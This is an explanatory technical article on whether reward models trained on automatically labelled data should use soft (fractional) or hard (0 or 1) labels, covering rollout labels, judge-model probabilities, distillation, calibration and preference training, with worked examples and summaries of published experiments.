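# Soft and Hard Labels for Training Reward Models on Automatically Labelled Data

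## What are soft and hard labels, and where do automatic labels come from?

A reward model is trained to score another model's output. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from mathematical reasoning, where the other model, called the policy, is a language model that writes out solutions step by step. Researchers use the scores either to pick the best of several solutions or as the reward signal for training the policy further.

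A reward model learns from labelled examples. A hard label is either 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), while a soft label can be any value from 0 to 1. People who label by hand usually mark each example right or wrong, so the choice between hard and soft labels seldom comes up. Automatic labelling often produces a fraction or a probability, which can be kept as a soft label or rounded to a hard one.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

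An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Its labels are easy to produce when the answers are known, because a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. But a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also gets a 1. A process reward model scores each step, so it needs a label for each step. An early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), concluded that outcome labels are enough when only the final answer matters, and that step-level feedback helps when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

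Step labels from people are expensive. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,085,590 of them and kept about 800,000 after quality control. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and they were given further test questions throughout the work. The labels covered some 12,000 mathematics problems, with solutions from a single model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, call step-level annotation "prohibitively expensive", and most later work has tried to avoid it.

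### Three sources of automatic labels

Steps can instead be labelled automatically, using the problem's known answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model complete it eight times. It checked each completion, called a rollout, against the known answer and based the step's label on the share that matched. The paper labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems this way, without anyone checking the steps by hand. This takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs eighty completions to produce ten labels.

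Labels can also come from a judging model, a language model that reads the problem and the solution and gives a verdict on each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters to judge 860,000 solutions. The reliability of such verdicts varies with the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns systems that search for documents before they answer, a human audit of 50 solution attempts agreed with the judging model on 84% of the steps. A second audit, by a stronger model, found nearly perfect agreement on steps that state an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance-level agreement) and almost none on intermediate reasoning steps (0.12), though reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit. Judging also requires computation. Duan and colleagues estimate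 that the labels for Zhang and colleagues' released reward model, which combined rollouts with a judge, took more than 2^34 (about 17 billion) generated tokens.

The remaining source is an earlier reward model. Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model, trained on the human labels, to label data for much smaller ones. The large model estimated the probability that each step was wrong, and they marked the step as wrong if this exceeded 20%. Here, the teacher is the model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. A model can also be its own teacher. For one baseline in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model partly on its own high-confidence predictions. In *ConsistRM* (2026), a reward model learns from its own labels, averaged with those it gave in earlier rounds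 of training.

Duan and colleagues' system is similar to these, but it uses its reward model only to select the solutions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. A judging model then labels those solutions.

Strictly, a pseudo-label is a label that a trained model predicts and that training then treats as true. A judge's verdicts and a reward model's predictions both fit this definition. A rollout label does not, because each ending, though written by a model, is checked against an answer key. The literature uses the term more loosely. For example, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes *FreePRM* (2025) as pseudo-labelling steps based only on the final answer.

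### Turning rollouts into labels

Suppose a policy writes a four-step solution, and a researcher samples eight rollouts after each step. All eight rollouts reach the correct answer after step 1, six after step 2, one after step 3, and none after step 4.

If M of K rollouts succeed, the soft label is M/K. A hard label needs a cut-off, and two are in use. The more common one marks a step as correct if any rollout succeeds (M ≥ 1). The stricter one requires at least half of the rollouts to succeed (M/K ≥ 0.5).

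| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 8 rollouts | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Hard label, any success counts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard label, at least half must succeed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 is difficult to label because the lenient rule gives it the same label as step 2, from which the policy usually finishes correctly, while the strict rule gives it the same label as step 4, from which the policy never finished correctly.

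Wang and colleagues defined both the soft label and the lenient hard label, and Zhang and colleagues adopted both. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on writing software tests, uses the strict rule, but only for the first step of a solution and for steps that follow a prefix with no successes. For other steps, the label depends on progress relative to what came before. Wang and colleagues trained their published reward model on hard labels because they could represent each of the two labels as a special word in the model's vocabulary and use an ordinary language-model training pipeline unchanged.

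### Three meanings of "soft"

The 0.75 in the table is a measured success rate, from six successes in eight trials. With eight trials, the label can only be a multiple of 1/8, and it has sampling error. If the true success rate is 0.75, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.15, so another eight trials could easily give 5/8 or 7/8.

A model's stated confidence can give the same figure with no counting at all. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual method. The researcher asks the model whether a step is correct, takes the raw scores (logits) that it assigns to "yes" and "no", and converts them into a probability:

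r = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no))

If the score for "yes" is 1.1 higher than the score for "no", r is 0.75. The formula does not guarantee calibration, which would mean here that three quarters of the steps with r = 0.75 are correct. A later section covers calibration.

Uniform label smoothing also produces numbers between 0 and 1, but it adds no information about any particular step. It moves every hard label towards 0.5 by a fixed amount, usually to discourage the trained model from making extreme predictions. For two classes the formula is y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/2. With ε at 0.1, every 1 becomes 0.95 and every 0 becomes 0.05. The strict hard labels in the table become 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, so steps 1 and 2 still have the same label even though their rollout results differed.

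So a reported gain from "soft labels" may come from any of these, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### A valid step and a promising step

Labels also differ in what they are meant to measure. Step correctness is whether a step is logically valid given what precedes it, while success probability is the chance that a given policy reaches the correct answer from that point. The two are mostly correlated on easy problems, which makes it tempting to substitute one for the other.

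On hard problems, a valid step can have a very low chance of leading to a correct answer. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to the exercise "Simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°", which their policy solved in only 0.1% of its attempts. An early step rewrites tan 100° as sin 100°/cos 100°. That step is valid whatever happens later, but the policy must still choose the right chain of identities, which is the hard part. The 0.1% figure is for the problem as a whole. If the success rate after this step is about the same, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.999^8, or about 99.2%. The soft label will almost certainly be 0, and so will the hard label under either rule. Rounding doesn't cause the problem, because the rollouts estimate the success probability quite accurately, and that probability is close to zero even though the step is valid. *MM-PRM* (2025) makes the same observation about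 problems with pictures, where a sound step can score low because the problem is ambiguous or visually complex.

A faulty step can also be labelled correct, because the policy may later repair the mistake or reach the right answer in spite of it. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty steps. The share was larger for harder problems.

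Success probability also depends partly on the policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore includes the policy in its definition of the label. With a much stronger model, the label on the same rewriting step in the trigonometry exercise could rise from 0 to 1. Step correctness does not change with the solver, but it is hard to define after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a step that follows validly from a wrong equation is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites this ambiguity as the reason to define the label by the position of the first error. Lightman and colleagues' labellers also stopped at the first error.

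Researchers disagree about which quantity a label should represent, and the direct comparisons below depend partly on the answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a reward model trained on both, with hard labels for step correctness from a judging model and labels for success probability from rollouts.

### From step scores to a choice

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N complete solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. N was 8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 256 in Wang and colleagues' and up to 1,860 in Lightman and colleagues'. The method can only find a correct solution if one is among the samples. On the seven benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, at least one of the eight samples was right for 74.7% of problems on average, while a majority vote over the final answers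 was right for 66.2%. A reward model choosing among those samples could therefore beat majority voting by at most about 8.5 percentage points on average.

Step-by-step search uses the scores before a solution is finished. Gan and colleagues used a version called beam search. They kept four partial solutions at a time, extended each in up to twelve ways, scored the resulting candidates (up to 48) and continued with the best four. They discarded the rest, including any that might have led to a correct solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a more cautious variant, lookahead search, in which the policy writes a few more steps from each candidate before the reward model scores it. This requires more computation than beam search.

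Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a process reward model gives one per step. The step scores are usually combined by multiplying them, taking the lowest, or taking the last, and the choice can change which solution wins. For example, suppose one solution has step scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 1.00, and another has 0.50 for all three steps. The first solution wins by product (0.19 against 0.125) and by last score (1.00 against 0.50), but the second wins by lowest score (0.50 against 0.25).

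If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the steps before it are, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. Lightman and colleagues used the product for that reason, and noted that it slightly penalises long solutions. For example, twenty steps at 0.98 each give a product of 0.67, while five give 0.90. The choice between the product and the minimum made little difference in their tests. Both methods, under two ways of treating steps labelled neutral, gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%.

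The reasoning fails for scores that estimate success probability, because each score already accounts for the remaining steps. If a policy has an even chance of success before step 1 and still has one after three sound steps, the solution should get 0.5, but multiplying the three scores gives 0.125. Zhang and colleagues argue for using the last score here, since it is based on everything written so far. In their experiments, the last score did clearly better than the product or the minimum for reward models trained on rollout labels, but worse for those trained on labels from people or from a judge. They add that using a process reward model this way moves it away from its original purpose of checking the steps.

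## What does a reward model learn from a soft label that a hard label does not teach?

The answer depends on the loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from its label and which training tries to reduce. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for right-or-wrong labels, works with fractions as well as with 0 and 1.

### The loss and its gradient

Suppose a step has the label q and the model predicts p. The cross-entropy loss is

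L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

A label of 1 leaves only the first term of the loss, and a label of 0 leaves only the second. A label of 0.75 gives three quarters of the loss for a right step plus one quarter of the loss for a wrong one.

The model does not output p directly. It outputs a logit z, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training moves z against the gradient, the derivative of L with respect to z. By the chain rule, this is the product of two derivatives:

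dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves

dL/dz = p − q

Training lowers the logit when the prediction is above the label, raises it when the prediction is below, and leaves it unchanged when they are equal. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for a step with a soft label of 0.75. The gradient is 0.15, so training lowers the logit. Rounding the label to 1 changes the gradient to −0.1, so training raises the logit instead. It keeps doing so because the prediction would reach 1 only if the logit were infinite.

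The two gradients differ by exactly as much as the two labels do, so a soft label of 0.99 trains a model almost as a hard label of 1 would. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019) used the predictions of BERT, a language model, as soft labels for training smaller networks. The predictions were so confident that they were close to hard labels, and they worked only slightly better than hard labels did.

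Raw training losses for hard and soft labels are not comparable. The lowest possible loss is 0 for a hard label but 0.56 for a soft label of 0.75 (with natural logarithms).

### Steps the model cannot tell apart

A large enough model could reproduce the label of every step it trained on, but it has to predict the labels of new steps from their similarity to those steps, and many steps that it represents similarly have different labels. Suppose it gives the same prediction p to n steps with labels q₁ to qₙ. The total gradient is the sum of the differences p − qᵢ, which is zero when p equals the average label, so the average is the best single prediction.

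This can matter even when the steps are not identical. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) analyses classifiers trained on soft labels from a teacher with the same architecture, and interprets the effect as averaging labels among inputs with highly correlated features.

Now take four steps that the model cannot tell apart, from which the policy succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Labelling rule | Labels | Best prediction |
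|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Hard, cut at one half | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Hard, any nonzero value counts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The first figure, 0.65, is the policy's chance of success from one of these steps picked at random. The second is the share of steps from which the policy succeeds at least half the time, and the third is the share from which it can succeed at all. All three are correct averages, but only the first is a success probability. (The table assumes that the probabilities are known. With eight rollouts per step, the last step would fail all eight about 17% of the time, and the lenient rule would teach about 0.96.)

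Hard labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose every step in one group of look-alike steps has a success probability of 0.55, while a second group has three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.45. A model trained on soft labels learns a score of 0.55 for the first group and 0.825 for the second. With hard labels set by a threshold of 0.5, it learns 1.00 and 0.75, so a search using the hard-label scores would prefer the group with the lower chance of success.

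This comparison assumes that the reward model should predict the probability of success. If it should instead judge whether steps are correct, 0.65 is not necessarily the right prediction. If all four steps are logically valid, the right prediction is 1.00, which the lenient rule happens to give.

Much of the research on soft labels concerns images with many possible classes, and some of the benefit found there cannot carry over to a right-or-wrong reward model. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, split the error of a soft label into two parts. One part depends on the probability of the class that the hard label names, and the other on how the soft label divides the remaining probability among the other classes. They conclude that information about those other classes matters most in any additional supervision,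 such as the information that a photograph labelled "truck" looks more like a car than a frog. With only "right" and "wrong", there is a single other class, so the second part is always zero and a soft label adds only the probability of the class that the hard label names.

### Preferences between two answers

Many reward models learn instead from labels that record which of two answers is better. In the standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that the first answer is preferred is the sigmoid of the score gap, r₁ − r₂. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score often comes from a small linear layer on top of a language model's final hidden state.

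*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on score differences. The formulas above therefore still hold, with the gap in place of the logit. The gradient is zero when the predicted preference equals the label, that is, when

r₁ − r₂ = log(q / (1 − q))

A soft label of 0.9 sets a target gap of log 9, or about 2.20, and a label of 0.6 sets a target of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Rounding turns both labels into 1, so they no longer distinguish the clear preference from the close one. With a label of 1, the gradient is negative at every finite gap. It is −0.1 at a gap of 2.20 and still −0.007 at a gap of 5. The gap therefore keeps growing until training ends or something else limits it, such as a penalty on large weights or similar pairs with the opposite label.

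Soft labels also constrain each other. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the two score gaps add up to 2.60, which implies that A beats C with probability 0.93. A label of 0.7 for A against C would conflict with the other two, and the model could fit all three labels only approximately. Hard labels for the same three pairs require only that the scores be in the right order.

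*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which uses the cross-entropy loss with fractional preference labels, gives some evidence on runaway score gaps. In one experiment, reward models with one and two billion parameters were trained on 32,768 pairs with varying shares of ties, which were labelled 0.5. Each model's cross-entropy was measured against soft labels from a much larger reward model. Without ties, the two-billion-parameter model had a loss of 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 0.5 for every pair. With ties in a quarter of the pairs, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.7%. The loss on a pair can exceed the size of its score gap by at most 0.69, so an average loss of 6.48 means that the gaps averaged at least about 5.8, equivalent to a predicted preference of 99.7%. Gaps that large produce a high loss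 when the model ranks a pair wrongly, and also when it ranks the pair correctly but the soft label is well below 1. The ties replaced other training pairs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the label.

When every pair was labelled a tie, accuracy fell to 34% for the smaller model and 48% for the larger. Giving all answers the same score fits such labels perfectly, so they gave the models no training signal for ranking answers.

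Stopping at the soft label can lead to a worse policy, however. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) illustrates this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which one peak of the training data lay among low-reward actions. The paper fitted reward scores to preference pairs, then computed a policy by multiplying the data distribution by the exponential of the score. Scores from soft labels matched the preferences, but the resulting policy still favoured a low-reward action that was common in the data. The policy from hard labels put more probability on high-reward actions, presumably because the larger gaps between scores outweighed the data distribution.

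The paper's own method weights each pair by multiplying the score gap by 2q − 1 inside the loss, where q is the soft label. It keeps pushing the gap up, as a hard label would. A pair labelled 0.95 has a factor of 0.9 and trains almost normally, while a pair labelled 0.5 has a factor of 0 and no effect. Under the ordinary soft-label loss, a pair labelled 0.5 pulls the two scores together.

### Drawing a 0 or 1 at random

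Hard labels can be drawn at random instead of rounded. A step with q = 0.75 then gets a label y that is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the expected loss is the same as for the soft label. The gradient of a single draw is p − y, which on average is p − q. Its variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5, 0.09 when q is 0.9 and zero when q is 0 or 1. Random labels are therefore noisier than rounded ones, but they keep the average target at q, which rounding shifts. For the four steps in the table, the expected average of the random labels is 0.65. A training pipeline that accepts only 0 and 1 could use these labels unchanged.

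Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft and hard labels on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that about 50 people each sorted into one of ten classes. They trained one network on the vote shares as soft labels and another on a single label per image, redrawn from those shares before each pass through the data. Over ten runs, the two networks performed nearly equally. Measured against the human vote shares on held-out images, the average loss was 0.505 with drawn labels and 0.510 with soft labels, and the calibration error was about 0.019 for both. Training on the majority vote, which is equivalent to rounding the soft label to a hard one, gave a loss of 0.728 and a calibration error of 0.070. Accuracy differed much less, at 87.0% with drawn labels, 86.9% with soft labels and 85.7% with the majority vote.

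Redrawing the labels less often raised the loss, from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when the network kept each drawn label for 5, 10 or 50 passes. This fits the formulas, because many draws for an image average out to its soft label, while a single draw that never changes is often wrong. Assigning the vote shares to the wrong images cut accuracy to 12%, close to chance, so the useful information was in the match between each image and its own votes.

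With only 5 votes per image, hard labels drawn from the votes gave a slightly lower loss than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586). The experiment compared soft labels with three ways of supplying hard labels, at four vote counts each. The hard labels had the lower loss in all twelve comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The networks trained on hard labels also ended up in flatter regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. Networks that went through the votes in a fixed order, with no fresh draws, reached regions just as flat, which suggests that noise from the draws doesn't explain the flatness.

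*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. Networks trained on similar photographs using one person's label at a time had a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.33 for networks trained on the averaged votes, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

For reward models, the results favour soft labels more clearly. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher and trained their two smaller models either on its preference probabilities or on 0-or-1 labels drawn from those probabilities. On RewardBench, a benchmark separate from the training data, the smaller student reached 81.9% accuracy when trained on the probabilities and 76.7% when trained on the drawn labels. The larger student reached 87.0% and 82.4%. On held-out pairs from the training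 dataset, the difference was half a percentage point or less.

Redrawing the labels may explain why the image experiments gave different results. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's network made 200 passes through its data, so each image's label could be drawn up to 200 times. If Liu and colleagues drew each label once and kept it, as is normal when building a dataset, a pair with a soft label of 0.7 had a 30% chance of having the wrong label throughout training.

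Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a gap. They prove that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise in a sample of a given size, is never higher when the labels are the underlying probabilities than when they are drawn from those probabilities. A lower value gives a tighter upper bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but it does not guarantee that the soft-label model will do better in any given case.

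### What rounding does to the student's calibration

*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (Xia and Wainwright, 2024) studies a teacher that has information its student lacks. Only some examples have true labels, but all come with extra information W that is available only during training. The teacher learns to predict the true label from both the input X and W, then labels the remaining examples. The student learns to predict labels from X alone. A judging model is in a similar position to the teacher if it sees an answer key that the reward model will not.

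Their theorem bounds the student's error. For a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, it holds with high probability that

‖f̂ − f*‖ ≤ (2L/γ + 1) r_N + (2/γ) ‖h̃ − h*‖ + (1 + √(L/γ)) τ_N

Here f̂ is the student and f* is the best predictor that uses only X. The term r_N is the error that would remain if all N examples had true labels, and τ_N is a usually smaller term for random fluctuation. The constants L and γ describe how steep and how curved the loss is. The middle term measures the quality of the teacher's labels. In it, h̃(x) is the average label that the teacher gives to examples with input x, and h*(x) is the average an ideal teacher would give.

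The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that true labels are missing purely at random, and that predictions are bounded. It also assumes that the loss does not change too abruptly and that it curves upwards around the best predictor. Finally, it assumes that the student minimises the loss on its training data, which a large neural network may not do.

The middle term contains only averages, so errors that cancel out for a given x add nothing to it. This matters for the choice of label because the errors of randomly drawn labels cancel out, while those of rounded labels generally do not.

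Xia and Wainwright construct an example in which an event happens only if two other things, W and Z, both happen. The teacher sees W, but nobody sees Z. Suppose that for some input, W has a probability of 0.8 and Z of 0.6, so the true probability of the event is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An ideal teacher predicts 0.6 when W happens and 0 when it does not. These predictions average 0.48 when used as soft labels, and so do labels drawn at random from them. Rounding the predictions at one half instead makes the label 1 whenever W happens, so the labels average 0.8. If the probability of Z is 0.4, the true probability of the event is 0.32, but every rounded label is 0.

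So even a perfect teacher can produce a miscalibrated student if its predictions are rounded. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 200 of them with true labels, rounding did the most harm when the probability of Z was close to one half, which agrees with the theory. The example does not support using an imperfect teacher, because such a teacher's errors enter the middle term whether its labels are soft or drawn at random.

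A miscalibrated student can still be accurate. Xia and Wainwright also used records of 709 visits to predict which heart-attack patients would return to the emergency room with a cardiovascular problem within six months, and rounded labels gave slightly better accuracy than random ones. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction falls on the correct side of one half, so a student can overstate its probabilities without losing accuracy. Best-of-N depends on the order of the scores, which rounding can preserve or reverse, as it does for the two groups of steps above.

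### When the teacher and the student are the same model

Hard and soft labels from a trained model have separate histories. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) traces self-training, in which a model learns from its own predicted hard labels, to work by Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995, and to the 2013 paper by Lee that popularised the term "pseudo-label". Soft labels come from knowledge distillation, for which the usual reference is a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. According to Sugiyama and Uchida, distillation began as a way to compress a large model by training a smaller one to reproduce its output probabilities. In self-distillation, a later variant, the two models have the same architecture.

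Distillation research has since treated soft labels as a trade-off between bias and variance, notably in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021). In Liu and colleagues' version, the bias comes from the student inheriting the teacher's mistakes, and the variance falls because the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than individual labels.

In self-training, a student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher and reads the same inputs learns nothing from soft labels. Its prediction p equals the label q on every example, so by the gradient formula every gradient is zero, however much unlabelled data there is. Hard labels drawn at random with probability q give a gradient that is zero on average, so they add only noise.

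Hard labels push each of the model's scores away from one half, towards 0 or 1. A step that the model scores at 0.7 gets the label 1 and a gradient of −0.3, which raises the score. A step scored at 0.3 gets the label 0 and a gradient of 0.3, which lowers it. The direction depends only on the existing score, so a score of 0.7 rises whether the step is valid or faulty. If 70% of the steps scored at 0.7 are valid, the model starts out calibrated on them and becomes overconfident.

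In practice, the student is rarely an exact copy of the teacher. It may be smaller or start from different weights, or the teacher may have access to the answer key. The labels may also include judgements from earlier rounds of training, as in *ConsistRM*. In all these cases p and q can differ, so the student can learn from soft labels.

Evidence also suggests that a model's own hard labels can help. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) found that image classifiers improved when retrained on their own predictions, rounded to a single class. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* proves that such gains are possible when every example already has a label. A plausible reason is that a model that averages over similar examples can predict the right class for a mislabelled example, so retraining can replace the wrong label with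 the right one.

Unlabelled solutions have no given labels to improve on, so the benefit depends on how the model's scores compare with the truth. If 90% of the steps scored at 0.7 are valid, hard labels move the score in the right direction, at least at first. If only half are valid, hard labels make the error worse. Soft labels from an exact copy of the model would leave the error unchanged in either case. A researcher cannot tell which case applies from the scores alone and needs some steps with independently checked labels.

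## How is a trained model's output turned into a soft label?

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To estimate the probability that a step is correct, a researcher has to decide which of these token probabilities to use and how to combine them. An earlier reward model outputs a score directly, but the score may measure something other than what the new labels should measure. Most methods therefore correct the model's output. Some also convert a soft value into a hard label.

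### Reading a verdict from token probabilities

The simplest procedure, described in the first section, turns a judging model's scores for two possible verdicts into a probability. The verdicts can be single symbols, such as "+" for a correct step and "−" for an incorrect one. The researcher reads the probabilities of both symbols at the point where the reply would begin, so the judge does not have to write anything. If "+" has a probability of 0.45 and "−" has 0.15, the label is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

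The division is needed because the two probabilities rarely add up to 1. In this example, the remaining 0.40 belongs to other replies, such as a full sentence. The label does not show how large that remainder was. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give a label of 0.75, even though the judge would almost never reply with either symbol. A low sum suggests that the prompt is not producing verdicts, so the sum is worth checking before using the labels.

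The same method works for preferences between two answers. An early and influential example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. They used the normalised probabilities of the options "(A)" and "(B)" as the preference label for a reward model. They reported that these soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1, and suspected that this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

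When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were far too close to 0 or 1. The written reasoning usually ends by naming the reply the judge considers better, so the matching option gets a probability near 1 even when the two replies are about equally good. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the labels, replacing any probability above 0.6 with 0.6 and any below 0.4 with 0.4. A looser clamp, at 0.2 and 0.8, also helped, but less. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme replies. This may be because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 sets a target score gap of 4.60, while a label of 0.6 sets a target of only 0.41.

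If nearly all the raw probabilities are close to 0 or 1, clamping turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. Uniform label smoothing with ε at 0.8 would turn hard labels into the same two numbers, so the clamped labels, though soft, give no more information about any particular pair than hard labels would. A later section covers corrections for overconfidence that use measured accuracy.

*RLAIF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, applied the method to summaries, using the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". To correct for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, the researchers ran the judge once in each order and averaged the results. If a summary gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.7. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71%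 of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human preferences. These figures compare AI labels with human labels, so they are not evidence about whether soft labels work better than hard ones.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes G-Eval, which prompts the judge for a score on a scale and averages the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. If 3 and 4 each have a probability of 0.5, the result is 3.5. Many newer judges are generative reward models, which write a critique before their verdict. The critique usually determines the verdict, so the verdict token's probability is close to 0 or 1, the same problem that Bai and colleagues had. One solution is to sample several critiques and count the verdicts. If six of eight critiques favour the second answer, its label is 0.75. This requires generating eight full critiques, whereas reading a token probability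 takes a single pass through the text.

### Scoring where the first error is

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* extends the two-symbol method from single steps to whole solutions. The extended method scores every possible position of the first error, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, as the judge. It uses neither human labels nor an answer key.

To score position j, the researchers write "+" after each step before j and "−" after step j, then feed the marked solution to the judge. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the normalised probabilities of the two symbols at each step, the score is

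S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ log p⁺ₜ, summed over the steps t before j

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all steps. Taking the exponential of each score turns it into a probability. For example, if a three-step solution has "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that it has no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216.

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
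| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 |

The four probabilities add up to 1 and together form a soft label for the whole solution, whereas a hard label would name only step 3.

The method then scores several solutions together, because earlier research found that language models judge more reliably when they are given several items at once. Each batch joins about 13 marked solutions, with 80 steps in total, into one text. When the judge scores a solution, the previous solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples. The joint score is the average over the batch.

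Joint scoring can give a batch of identical labels a high score whatever the solutions contain, because after a dozen solutions marked as free of errors, the judge predicts the same mark for the next one. The researchers saw this happen when every solution was labelled wrong from the first step and when every solution was labelled free of errors. They added a penalty that applies when more than 75% of a batch, weighted slightly by solution length, falls into these two categories.

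The reward model is a copy of the judge with a small number of additional trainable weights. For each solution, it outputs a probability distribution p over the possible error positions. Training draws a position for each solution from this distribution and uses the joint score as the reward in reinforcement learning. There is no fixed set of labels, since the judge scores new proposals throughout training. The objective for a solution is, in simplified form,

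E[S(j)] + γH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when all positions are equally likely. The constant γ sets the weight of the entropy term.

The entropy term determines how soft the label is. For a solution scored on its own, the best p is proportional to exp(S/γ). Without the entropy term, all the probability would go to the highest-scoring position, as with a hard label. With γ at 1, the best p is the judge's own distribution, shown in the table. With γ at 3, it is flatter, with probabilities of 0.19, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.25. Joint scoring changes this balance because the label for one solution also affects the scores of those after it. During training, the entropy fell almost to zero by step 400 with γ at 1, while the distribution stayed nearly uniform with γ at 9. The researchers chose 3 after looking at the training curves.

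They trained the model on the solutions in Lightman and colleagues' dataset, without the human labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version.

The most direct test was ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Its main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The baseline was the same judge scoring each solution separately and choosing the most likely position. The problems become harder from left to right.

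| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without training | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised reward model | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 15 percentage points on faulty Omni-MATH solutions, where accuracy rose from 19% to 34%. The reward model still failed to locate the first error in about two thirds of them. The paper attributes the gains to joint scoring, but the baseline lacked both joint scoring and training, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The paper also acknowledges that the model may be behind the best supervised reward models on this benchmark.

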